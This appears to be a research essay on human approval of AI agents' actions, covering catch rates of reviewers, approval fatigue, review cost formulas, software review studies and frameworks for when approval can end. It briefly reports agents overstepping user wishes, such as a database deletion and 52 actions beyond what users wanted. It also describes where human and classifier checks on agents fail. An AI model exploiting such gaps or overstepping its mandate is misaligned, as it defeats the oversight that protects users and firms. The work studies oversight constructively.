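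One group of 460 participants chose without help. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

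The professionals followed the fair and the generic system about equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The generic system shifted their choices against women and Italians despite the warning. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. Even when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, however, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

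The researchers concluded that they had observed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, and not automation bias. These reviewers often disagreed, which complicates the usual complaint that approvers agree with everything. But they disagreed partly to satisfy their own preferences, and this did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. Choosing between two applicants is also quite different from approving a long series of actions, so the experiment is better evidence on whether people correct a biased system than on approval fatigue.

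### Experiments on approving agents' actions

The largest experiment on approval itself comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked with the agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

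Anthropic ran the same commands past "auto mode", an automated classifier that blocks risky actions, and it stopped 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. Human reviewers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%), so a firm that used both would have stopped 943, barely more than with the classifier alone.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting months of work. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the timing of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. Still, 13.6% is so low for a clearly dangerous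 command that these weaknesses seem unlikely to fully explain the result.

Hossain and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake. They assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four versions of an approval screen and asked each to approve or deny 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions refused | Safe actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
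| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Better evidence raised the catch rate considerably, but it also made people refuse more safe actions. The researchers' estimate of the difference between the last two screens is compatible with no effect on unsafe approvals. They did not preregister their analysis, which they call exploratory. The two screens with full evidence also took more time than the retailer's employee has.

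Showing people more of an agent's work doesn't always help them catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants could follow every step the agent took. When they asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 completed attempts still ended with a wrong answer. A redesigned display in the last study helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected, but the misplaced confidence is a reason not to judge a review screen by how well reviewers like it.

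### What a 97% approval rate shows

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic suggests the high rate means many users click through by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone cannot support that conclusion. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. In the refund desk illustration, the agent is right 980 times out of 1,000, so a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of its decisions. An employee who stopped half of the 20 wrong decisions and refused 1% of the right ones would also approve about 98%, because she would refuse about 20 in total. Someone who refused 20 decisions at random would have the same approval rate.

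Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. They may pay more attention to plans, or plans may contain more to disagree with or be easier to judge. The 13.6% catch rate is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, because in the experiment Anthropic knew that the right answer was no.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined human review of code written by AI agents and found that reviewers approved more over time while writing 28% fewer comments. The study considers whether the agents had earned the reviewers' trust, a growing workload had pushed reviewers towards approval, or reviewers had got used to approving. It favours the last explanation, habituation, because it expects reviewers who had merely gained trust to keep inspecting the code as closely as before. That expectation seems too strict, since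 a sensible reviewer checks a reliable colleague's work less closely, and the study concedes that some of the reduction in effort may be rational.

### When reviewers do catch errors

Some reviewers do well, such as the radiologists described earlier, who were usually right when they overrode an AI tool. The studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed suggest that each of the following helps:

- Expertise in the task. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds, those with better diagnostic skills and specific training were less likely to accept wrong advice.
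- Time to think. People with less time to decide were more influenced by the AI system's answer, although this depended on the task.
- Judging first. People who saw the AI system's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.
- Knowing that the system makes mistakes. Managers or recruiters who hear about possible errors check its recommendations more thoroughly, at least in a study of personnel selection, and more thorough checking improved decisions.

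The personnel study also found that emphasising people's responsibility for the decision did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked. This is only one study, but it gives firms some reason to doubt that requiring a signature makes an approver careful.

Judging first also has drawbacks. In one of the reviewed experiments, people relied less on wrong advice when the system required them to think before accepting it, but they preferred systems that demanded less effort. In another, some people who had judged first kept their own answer even when the AI system could have corrected it. Judging first also removes much of the time saved by using an agent, so the retailer could perhaps use it for 50 large refunds a day but not for 1,000 small ones.

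These conditions differ from those on the refund desk. A specialist who receives a few difficult cases, sees the original evidence and has time to reach her own view may be a very good safeguard. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It reported in an earlier article that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and it called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

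### When review does more good than harm

Suppose the retailer's employee stops half of the agent's 20 wrong decisions each day and wrongly blocks 1% of its 980 right ones. Ten wrong decisions still take effect, and she blocks about ten right ones. The retailer had 20 bad outcomes a day without her and has 19.8 with her, so an employee who spends all day reviewing refunds has barely changed the number. (These figures, and all later ones about the refund desk, are illustrative.)

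Whether her work is worthwhile then depends on how bad each outcome is. Let *e* be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the share of right decisions that she refuses. *H* is the average harm of a wrong decision that takes effect, *W* the average harm of a wrong refusal and *K* the cost of reviewing one decision. Review helps when:

*c* × *e* × *H* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *W* + *K*

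The left side is the harm that review prevents per decision, and the right side is the harm it causes plus its cost. The table applies this to 1,000 decisions. The employee's catch rate and refusals are unchanged, and her wages are $200 a day.

| Harm of a wrong decision | Harm of a wrong refusal | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Result after wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $80 | $800 | $784 | $184 loss |
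| $80 | $20 | $800 | $196 | $404 gain |
| $80 | $150 | $800 | $1,470 | $870 loss |
| $5,000 | $150 | $50,000 | $1,470 | $48,330 gain |

If a wrong refusal costs only $20, because the customer complains and gets the money a day later, review is worth paying for. If it costs $150, because customers leave for good, the retailer would be better off without review even if the employee worked for free. With $5,000 at stake in each wrong decision, the same imperfect reviewer is very good value. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on the cost of mistakes as well as the reviewer's skill, and the answer may differ for small and large refunds.

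The agent's error rate matters just as much. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, review reduces the number of bad outcomes only when more than half of the reviewer's refusals are right. The employee just meets this condition, since 10 of her 19.8 refusals are right. If a new agent got 100 decisions wrong each day, she would stop 50 of them and refuse 9 correct ones, cutting bad outcomes from 100 to 59. If the agent improved until it got only 10 wrong, she would stop 5 and refuse about 10 correct ones, and bad outcomes would rise from 10 to about 15. Her review would become harmful because the agent had improved, even though she worked as well as before. This supports Baumann's view that a new agent should start with human approval, and his complaint about firms that never say when approval should end.

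The results from Hossain and colleagues show how much wrong refusals could matter. With the rates from their simplest screen, a reviewer of the retailer's 1,000 decisions would stop 9 wrong ones and refuse about 82 right ones. With the rates from their best screen, the reviewer would stop 15 wrong ones but refuse about 139 right ones. These estimates are too harsh on reviewers, because half of the actions in the experiment were unsafe and participants had good reason to be suspicious. If only 2% of decisions were wrong, people would probably refuse far fewer right ones but also miss more of the wrong ones.

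A firm should also count only the errors an approver catches that its other controls would have missed. In Anthropic's experiment, a person reviewing alone caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but adding her review to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point. Even a small improvement may justify the interruption for an action like the deletion at PocketOS, where a wrong approval can destroy the company's database and a wrong refusal only delays work by a few minutes. The interruption is much harder to justify for an $80 refund.

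### How to measure a catch rate

A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors among real cases and counting how many they stop. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors "canaries", and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a very similar method called habituation testing. The firm must block the test actions from taking effect, so that no one is paid if a reviewer misses one.

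The retailer could take wrong decisions it has already found through complaints and audits, change the customers' details and add ten a day to the employee's queue. These test cases should resemble the agent's real errors. If all ten were as obvious as a $9,000 refund for a $30 kettle, she would catch them and the retailer would learn nothing about how well she catches subtle errors. The retailer should also spread them over the day, since her catch rate may be much higher at 9 a.m. than at 4 p.m. Ten a day would raise the share of wrong decisions in her queue from 2% to about 3%. Adding many more could make her unusually alert, so the test would overstate her usual catch rate.

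After ten working days, the retailer would have 100 test cases. If the employee had stopped 50 of them, it would estimate her catch rate at 50%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a good reviewer from one who approves nearly everything, but not to tell whether a colleague who stopped 55 is better than she is.

The retailer also needs to measure wrong refusals, because an employee could score 100% on the planted errors by refusing every request. A second person could re-examine her refusals without knowing which ones the agent had got right. There are only about 20 a day, excluding the tests. The two checks would supply the catch rate and the rate of wrong refusals for the formula. They would also help the retailer use its approval records to judge the agent. For example, ten errors stopped at a catch rate of 50% would suggest that the agent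 made about 20.

Approval speed and how often people edit or refuse proposals are easier to collect, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* includes them in its evidence that approval works. A reviewer who approves a complicated claim in two seconds almost certainly hasn't read it. But one who takes a minute may not have spent it reading, so these measures are more useful for detecting poor review than for confirming that a review was careful.

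Planted errors also carry risks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure rather than its purpose. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. If every reviewer's catch rate falls to 5% by mid-afternoon, the problem is the job rather than the individual reviewers. The retailer would probably get more honest results if it told the employee that test cases exist and promised not to punish her for missing them.

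### Can an approval rule do harm?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can be harmful as well as ineffective. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people generally cannot provide the required oversight, yet the policies make it seem acceptable for governments to use faulty algorithms. He argues that the promise of a human check creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm.

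This could happen at the refund desk. Suppose the retailer will accept at most 20 wrong refund decisions a day. A vendor offers an agent that makes 50, and the retailer buys it because it expects the employee to stop nine in ten, leaving 5. If she stops only half, 25 take effect. The retailer would have rejected the agent if there were no approver, so the approval rule has led it to accept more errors than its limit.

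Green doesn't rule out human involvement in such decisions, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm. Most private firms have no equivalent public review, but they can easily demand the same evidence. In the example, a test with planted errors before the purchase would have exposed the retailer's mistake.

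Defenders of oversight can reply that it is meant to do more than catch errors. In *Better together*, Corrêa (2025) identifies several claims made for human oversight in discussions of the EU's AI Act, including that it reduces bias and error and that it creates accountability by giving the task to a natural person. If approvers catch few errors, the first claim is weaker, but the second may still hold. Someone whose loan application was rejected may reasonably want a person who can hear an objection and change the result, even if that person rarely spots errors unprompted.

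Another reply is that Green's evidence concerns oversight as organisations usually practise it, and they could practise it better. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotation, regular work without AI, reviewers who don't benefit from approving, and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They concede that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, and they haven't tested the full set of measures. Oversight might therefore be made to work, but a firm that wants to rely on it today needs stronger evidence. Green's argument is strongest where the approval rule is the reason for accepting the system, and weaker where the firm would have used the system anyway and has measured what the approver adds.

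A human approver may take the blame when an automated system fails. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the person nearest the system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation. She thinks accounts of accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 concentrate on the operators' mistakes and pay too little attention to the systems that limited what they could see and do.

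An approval log makes it very easy to blame the employee who approved a decision. If the agent pays a fraudulent $5,000 claim, the log shows that she clicked "approve" at 3.42 p.m., but not that she had 29 seconds to decide, couldn't see the customer's earlier claims and had a target of 1,000 requests a day. It also omits the managers who chose the agent, the screen and the target.

Elish's cases show that blame can fall on the wrong person, but not how often it does. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline responsible, not an employee. But a company can pay the customer and still discipline the clerk, so legal liability doesn't fully answer Elish's concern. It is fair to hold an approver responsible for ignoring something obvious if she had the time, information and authority to act on it. If she lacked any of these, blaming her is unjust. It probably won't make the next approver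 more careful either, if the personnel study is right that stressing responsibility does little to improve checking.

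## Does approving every action stall deployment?

Baumann argues that firms which never say when approval should end also never get the benefit of automation. "Stalling" can mean at least three things here:

- Delay to each decision. A customer who could have had her refund in seconds gets it an hour later, because her request waits for a person.
- A ceiling on volume. The agent can complete only as many refunds as its reviewers can approve.
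- A pilot that never advances. The agent may be good enough to act alone, but nobody set the condition for letting it, so the trial goes on.

Hiring more reviewers costs money, but it can shorten the delay and raise the number of actions that can be approved. It doesn't help when a pilot drags on because nobody has decided whether to deploy the agent.

### How many people does careful review take?

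The retailer's one employee has less than 29 seconds for each of her 1,000 daily refunds. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes, because she has to open the order, read the carrier's record and look for earlier claims. The retailer then needs 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, of review a day. If each person can spend six hours a day reviewing, the number of reviewers is:

1,000 × 2 minutes ÷ 360 minutes = 5.6

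With only three reviewers, the retailer has 18 hours of review a day, or 65 seconds per case. If the reviewers spent two minutes on each case, they would finish 540 a day and leave 460 for the next. After five days, 2,300 customers would be waiting. If they hurried to clear the queue instead, their catch rate would probably fall, and a manager who tracks only the backlog would miss the decline.

Careful review of small refunds may not be worth its price. Six reviewers at $200 a day cost $1,200. Even if they stopped all 20 wrong decisions, each costing $80, and never refused a right one, the retailer would gain $400 a day after wages. The single hurried employee, who stops half of the errors, saved the retailer $404 a day when a wrong refusal cost $20. If each wrong decision cost $5,000, the six reviewers would save $50,000 a day more than the single employee by stopping the other ten errors,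 for an extra $1,000 in wages.

An agent still saves labour when people approve every decision. If an employee without an agent needs five minutes to decide a refund, 1,000 refunds a day take about 14 people. Checking the agent's decisions takes about six. The retailer therefore gets more than half the labour saving it could get by removing people altogether, so Baumann's "never" is too strong for this kind of work. The ceiling matters more if the business grows, since 2,000 refunds a day would need 11 reviewers.

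### Why do queues form before reviewers are fully busy?

The staffing sum assumes that refund requests arrive evenly, which they don't. Take one reviewer who needs two minutes per case on average and can therefore clear 30 an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times vary (exponentially, in the standard model), the average time from a request's arrival to the reviewer's decision is:

review time ÷ (1 − load)

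The load is the share of the reviewer's capacity that incoming cases use. At 80%, or 24 cases an hour, each case takes an average of 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 minutes, including waiting and review. At 95%, or 28.5 cases an hour, it takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 minutes. The number of cases rises by 19% but the time quadruples, because a busier reviewer has less idle time to catch up after a rush. At 100%, the average wait keeps growing.

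A team handles requests faster than this formula suggests. If six reviewers shared one queue and the 1,000 requests arrived during their six hours of reviewing, they would be busy 93% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a case would still take less than six minutes on average, because a new request waits only when all six are occupied. Most of the retailer's delay would then probably come from its opening hours, since a request made at 8 p.m. waits until morning.

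Few customers will mind waiting six minutes for $80, though the same delay could be far too long during a cyberattack.

### What happened in software teams?

Before they had AI agents, many organisations already sent software changes for approval to a senior manager or a change advisory board outside the team that wrote them. *Streamlining change approval* summarises 2019 findings from DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and release software. DORA linked this external approval to slower delivery and found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. It attributes this to slow approval leading teams to release larger batches less often, which raises the risk of each release. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

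These findings are correlational. An organisation may have set up a board because its releases kept failing, and DORA says that organisations often respond to stability problems by adding approvals. A board that prevented some failures could therefore look useless in the data. DORA still recommends human approval, but by colleagues who review each other's changes, supported by automated tests. It warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications.

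A review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, quoted in the online system design reference sysdesign-wiki, found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and that some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. As with the 97% approval rate for Claude Code, this doesn't prove that the boards were careless, because teams may prepare a change better when they know a board will examine it.

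*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from the AI era, covering 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the product. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

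The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

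The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled, which suggests a limit on careful review. Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

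The company still reached its target in the tenth month, despite the limit on careful review. The share of pull requests it merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes declined slightly. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review. Late in the period, some pull requests were reviewed by AI and approved automatically. If the company had required careful human review of everything, it would probably have had to hire many more reviewers or miss the target.

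Two other results fit poorly with the idea that a shortage of reviewers is the bottleneck. First, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merger than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. Most of the extra time came after a reviewer had started, whereas a simple queue would add it before. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on these changes without asking for more rounds of revision, so the changes may have been harder to assess. Second, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. Something besides a shortage of reviewers must have held back work on the older code, unless reviewers were much scarcer there.

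The study covers one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools. It has no comparison company that kept human review for every change, so it can't show how much strict approval would have reduced output. Stable rates of reverted changes don't prove that quality held up, since they miss subtle defects and code that is hard to maintain. The researchers recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, though this company seems to have largely worked that out as it went along.

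Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed repositories from 224 organisations and found that pull requests with traceable AI use were less likely to receive a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the study weights its results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and that developers with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster than core members did. Both studies cover projects where people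 could skip review, so they provide little evidence about how much mandatory review would slow work down.

### Did Amazon bring approval back?

Amazon may never have introduced the senior sign-off for AI-assisted code changes that The Decoder reported. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied requiring it. In a public correction, Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false.

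Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, according to NDTV, which relays a Business Insider report on internal documents. Engineers would have to document each change and have two people review their work before making it. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's denial. The two are compatible if the new rules covered all code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

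AI's role in the outages is also still disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the Financial Times' finding that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that this reference was gone before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon says none of the outages involved AI-written code. The safest conclusion is that Amazon temporarily tightened human review of its most important retail systems, perhaps partly because of AI.

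In this case, delay was part of the purpose. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, wrote that the measures would introduce "controlled friction". He had some reason to want it, because internal documents described by NDTV attribute an outage on 5 March, with 6.3 million lost orders, to a change that someone deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. An approver might have missed the fault too, but a few hours' wait seems minor compared with a loss of that size.

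DORA warns that adding approvals after failures tends to make matters worse. Amazon's approval rule avoided some of that danger because it covered only critical systems and was supposed to last only while the company built automated safeguards. But the reports describe a 90-day limit that isn't tied to any result, so the rule won't stall deployment for long but could lapse before the safeguards work. Baumann's question about what evidence would end the requirement therefore applies to temporary rules too.

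### Is permanent approval the norm?

Many firms are giving up human approval, according to JumpCloud, which sells software for managing identities and access. The complaint that approval stalls deployment assumes that many still require it. Writing for the company in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, Krishna (2026) reports that the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share allowing such actions with no human review rose from 11% to 26%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review after the event.

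The size of this change is doubtful. Krishna gives no sample size and doesn't say whether the same organisations answered both times. The baseline is also uncertain. JumpCloud's *The Agentic IAM Pulse Report* (2026), published in April, also gives 11% for full autonomy, but Security Today's *JumpCloud Research Reveals AI Agents are Operating Without Governance in Critical Workflows*, which seems to describe the same research, says 24% of organisations let agents take high-risk actions without human supervision. The higher figure may cover only business-critical deployments, but if it were the right baseline, full autonomy would have risen by only two points.

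JumpCloud's headline also overstates its results. JumpCloud's *New Study* (2026), the press release for the July results, announces that most organisations have abandoned human oversight of AI. Yet in April the company described its middle category as automated action "with post-action review". This could include a person checking the log the next morning, which would be human oversight but not approval.

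KPMG's figures from late 2025 are roughly in line with JumpCloud's starting point. In KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), a survey of leaders at US organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, nearly half used human-in-the-loop controls across high-risk workflows, and 60% restricted agents' access to sensitive data without human oversight. KPMG gives its sample as 130 people, but its published tables count 305. The two surveys suggest that somewhat under half of organisations required approval for risky actions around the end of 2025. KPMG's figures can't confirm that approval has since collapsed, because they cover only one date and KPMG asked a different question.

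Even if JumpCloud's trend is right, it doesn't show that firms are passing Baumann's test. An organisation may have dropped approval because its agents met a threshold, or because its reviewers couldn't keep up. Krishna suspects the second, writing that teams "quietly remove" manual approvals that begin to feel like a bottleneck. JumpCloud sells controls for agents and would benefit from that diagnosis, but the diagnosis resembles what happened at the software company He and colleagues studied. A firm that never sets a condition for ending approval may therefore still end it without evidence.

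### What else keeps agents in pilots?

Deployment overall doesn't appear to have stalled. According to JumpCloud, more than six in ten organisations run agents in production. Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, surveyed over 1,500 IT decision-makers and reports that the average business has 28 agents deployed. But these counts don't show how much the agents are allowed to do without approval. The retailer's refund agent would count as deployed, even though a person must approve every refund.

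Where deployment does stall, firms have other explanations:

- Data security. In KPMG's survey, 80% of leaders named cybersecurity as a barrier to achieving their AI strategy and 77% named data privacy. Both shares had risen since the first quarter of 2025.
- Unclear value. The same survey found that 59% expected a measurable return on their AI investment within a year, which leaves a large minority who didn't say so. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month, and the researchers couldn't measure what the additional code was worth.
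- Poor reliability and difficult technology. Some 65% of KPMG's respondents cited the complexity of agent systems as the top barrier. An agent that keeps making expensive mistakes should stay in a pilot.
- Law and organisation. Roytburg reports Anthropic's estimate that AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in software and mathematics but currently automates about 33%, with legal constraints and institutional troubles among the causes.

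KPMG's deployment figures show how hard it is even to identify a stall. The share of organisations that had deployed agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third, then fell to 26% in the fourth. KPMG says the fall came because leaders were preparing larger systems and had adopted stricter definitions of an agent. It doesn't blame approval or accept that firms were retreating. Its explanation may be true, but KPMG sells advice on deploying agents, so it has an interest in playing down a retreat.

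Approval is also hard to separate from these other causes. A bank may require approval because it worries about customer data, and removing the approver would not remove that worry. Conversely, a manager may blame "security" for a delay when nobody has said what level of security would be enough, which is the failure Baumann describes under another name.

Security Today reports JumpCloud figures showing human approval at 48% among organisations testing agents and 29% among those using them in key business deployments. Firms may lift approval as their agents prove reliable, or firms that insist on approval may never get out of testing. Either explanation would fit the figures, because they compare organisations at different stages and don't follow any of them over time.

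The evidence therefore supports the three kinds of stalling to different degrees. Carefully reviewing every action necessarily causes delay and limits volume, because each review takes time. Field studies suggest, however, that firms under pressure often review less carefully or less often instead. Claims about endless pilots are mostly assertion, and none of these surveys counts the agents that perform well enough to act alone but still need approval because nobody set a condition for lifting it.

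An individual firm can more easily find out whether approval is stalling its deployment. DORA suggests measuring what share of changes need approval and how long they wait for it, separately for low, medium and high risk. The retailer could record when the agent finishes each refund, when a reviewer opens it and when she decides. To isolate the effect of approval on small refunds, it could also let a random half of those under $20 go out without prior approval for a month, then audit both halves and compare their speed, volume and errors.

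The retailer couldn't identify an endless pilot from timestamps, so it would have to ask whoever could end the pilot what they are waiting for. If they are waiting for a fix to the payment system, approval isn't holding the agent back. If nobody knows who could end the pilot, Baumann's explanation is probably right.

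## What should an organisation be able to state about each agent?

The agent's mandate should state what the retailer's refund pilot is waiting for. An organisation can turn Baumann's question into a readiness test by trying to fill in seven parts of a mandate for each of its agents.

| Part of the mandate | A failing answer | What a passing answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Class of decisions | "It handles refunds." | The type of case, the limits and the exclusions, so that two employees would sort a new case the same way |
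| Harm and reversibility | "Medium risk." | What each kind of error costs, who bears the cost, and how quickly staff can undo it |
| Evidence threshold | "When we trust it." | A result and a way of measuring it, both fixed before the trial, or a reason why no result would be enough |
| Monitoring | "We log everything." | Who checks which decisions, how often and against what |
| Escalation | "Contact the AI team." | A trigger that staff or software can recognise, and a named contact with the authority to act |
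| Owner | "The business owns it." | One person who has accepted the role and can change or suspend the agent's permissions |
| Withdrawal | "We'd look into any problems." | The events that bring approval back, and who can order this without asking anyone |

A good answer in one row doesn't make up for a missing answer in another. Thorough monitoring is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on the results. If only five of an agent's seven answers pass, its mandate is unfinished, and the organisation knows which two parts to work on.

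### How bad is an error, and can anyone undo it?

In an opinion article for Financial Express, Sandhya Arun, chief technology officer of the IT services company Wipro, proposes setting an agent's freedom separately for each action. She would base it on the consequences of an error and how easily someone can reverse the action.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Serious consequences | The agent may act within limits, if the firm can cap losses, detect errors and roll them back | A person authorises the action |
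| Minor consequences | The agent is a strong candidate for acting alone | The agent has narrow permissions, and checks run before it acts |

The refund agent can make two kinds of error, and one is easier to reverse than the other. If it wrongly refuses an $80 claim, an employee can pay the customer the next day. If it wrongly pays one, the retailer probably won't recover the money. Both errors are minor, but payments need a check beforehand. Software could do this by confirming that the order exists and that nobody has already refunded it.

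Arun adds that reversing an action doesn't necessarily repair the harm. Wipro has an interest in companies adopting AI, and Arun offers no evidence that firms using her grid do better. The grid is still more useful than a label such as "medium risk", because a firm using it has to state what an error would do.

### How does an agent earn more authority?

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, gives an unusually specific answer. HAIF stands for Human–AI Integration Framework, a scheme for teams that divide their work between people and AI. It has four tiers:

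- Tier 1: a person does the work with AI's help.
- Tier 2: the AI system does the work, and a person reviews all of it before delivery.
- Tier 3: the AI system acts, and people check a sample afterwards.
- Tier 4: the AI system acts within set limits, and people handle exceptions and carry out periodic audits.

To choose a tier, the team rates how well defined the task is (structure), how easily someone can check the result (verifiability), how much harm an error would do (consequence) and how well the AI system has performed this type of task so far (demonstrated capability).

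| Structure, verifiability and capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Low structure or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
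| Capability unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

The matrix would split the retailer's refunds into two groups. When the carrier's record shows that a parcel was lost, the claim is well defined and easy to check. An error would affect a customer, so the consequence is probably medium, and the agent could reach Tier 3 once its track record is "mature". When the carrier lists the parcel as delivered but the customer says it never came, the claim is hard to verify and stays in Tier 1, however many such claims the agent has handled.

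Capability can advance only through evidence gathered at lower tiers. A vendor's agent that has handled another shop's refunds very well still starts as "unproven" at the retailer. Promotion takes at least three work cycles from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more to Tier 3 and eight more to Tier 4. In Bara's worked example a cycle lasts two weeks, so reaching Tier 4 would take at least 32 weeks. The agent must also keep its error rate below the tier's threshold and make no critical errors, and the team must have the staff for the next tier's checks. Demotion is much faster, because one critical error is enough and any team member can trigger it without formal approval.

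A team new to Tier 3 starts by checking 20% of the output. For the refund agent, that means 200 decisions a day. At two minutes per decision, this would take 1.1 reviewers, compared with 5.6 to check everything.

HAIF has weaknesses as a guide to lifting approval. It counts cycles, but the amount of evidence in a cycle can vary widely. The refund agent makes 10,000 decisions in two working weeks, while an agent that renews supplier contracts might make four. The promotion rule also gives no figure for the error threshold, so a team that adopts it must still answer the hardest part of Baumann's question. Finally, the matrix bars AI from high-consequence work while its capability is unproven, so an agent can't gather the evidence it needs to be allowed in. A trial in which the agent makes decisions that nobody acts on would solve this, but the matrix doesn't include one.

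Even the invented software team in Bara's example doesn't follow the matrix closely. It places user documentation in Tier 2, although the nearest row gives Tier 1, then moves the task down after finding that the drafts need heavy revision. Real teams with deadlines would probably depart from the matrix in similar ways.

### Why isn't a good record enough?

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, separate three conditions for deploying an agent:

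- Technical support: evidence shows that the agent and its controls work as required.
- Permission: the law, the organisation's contracts and its own policies allow the agent to act.
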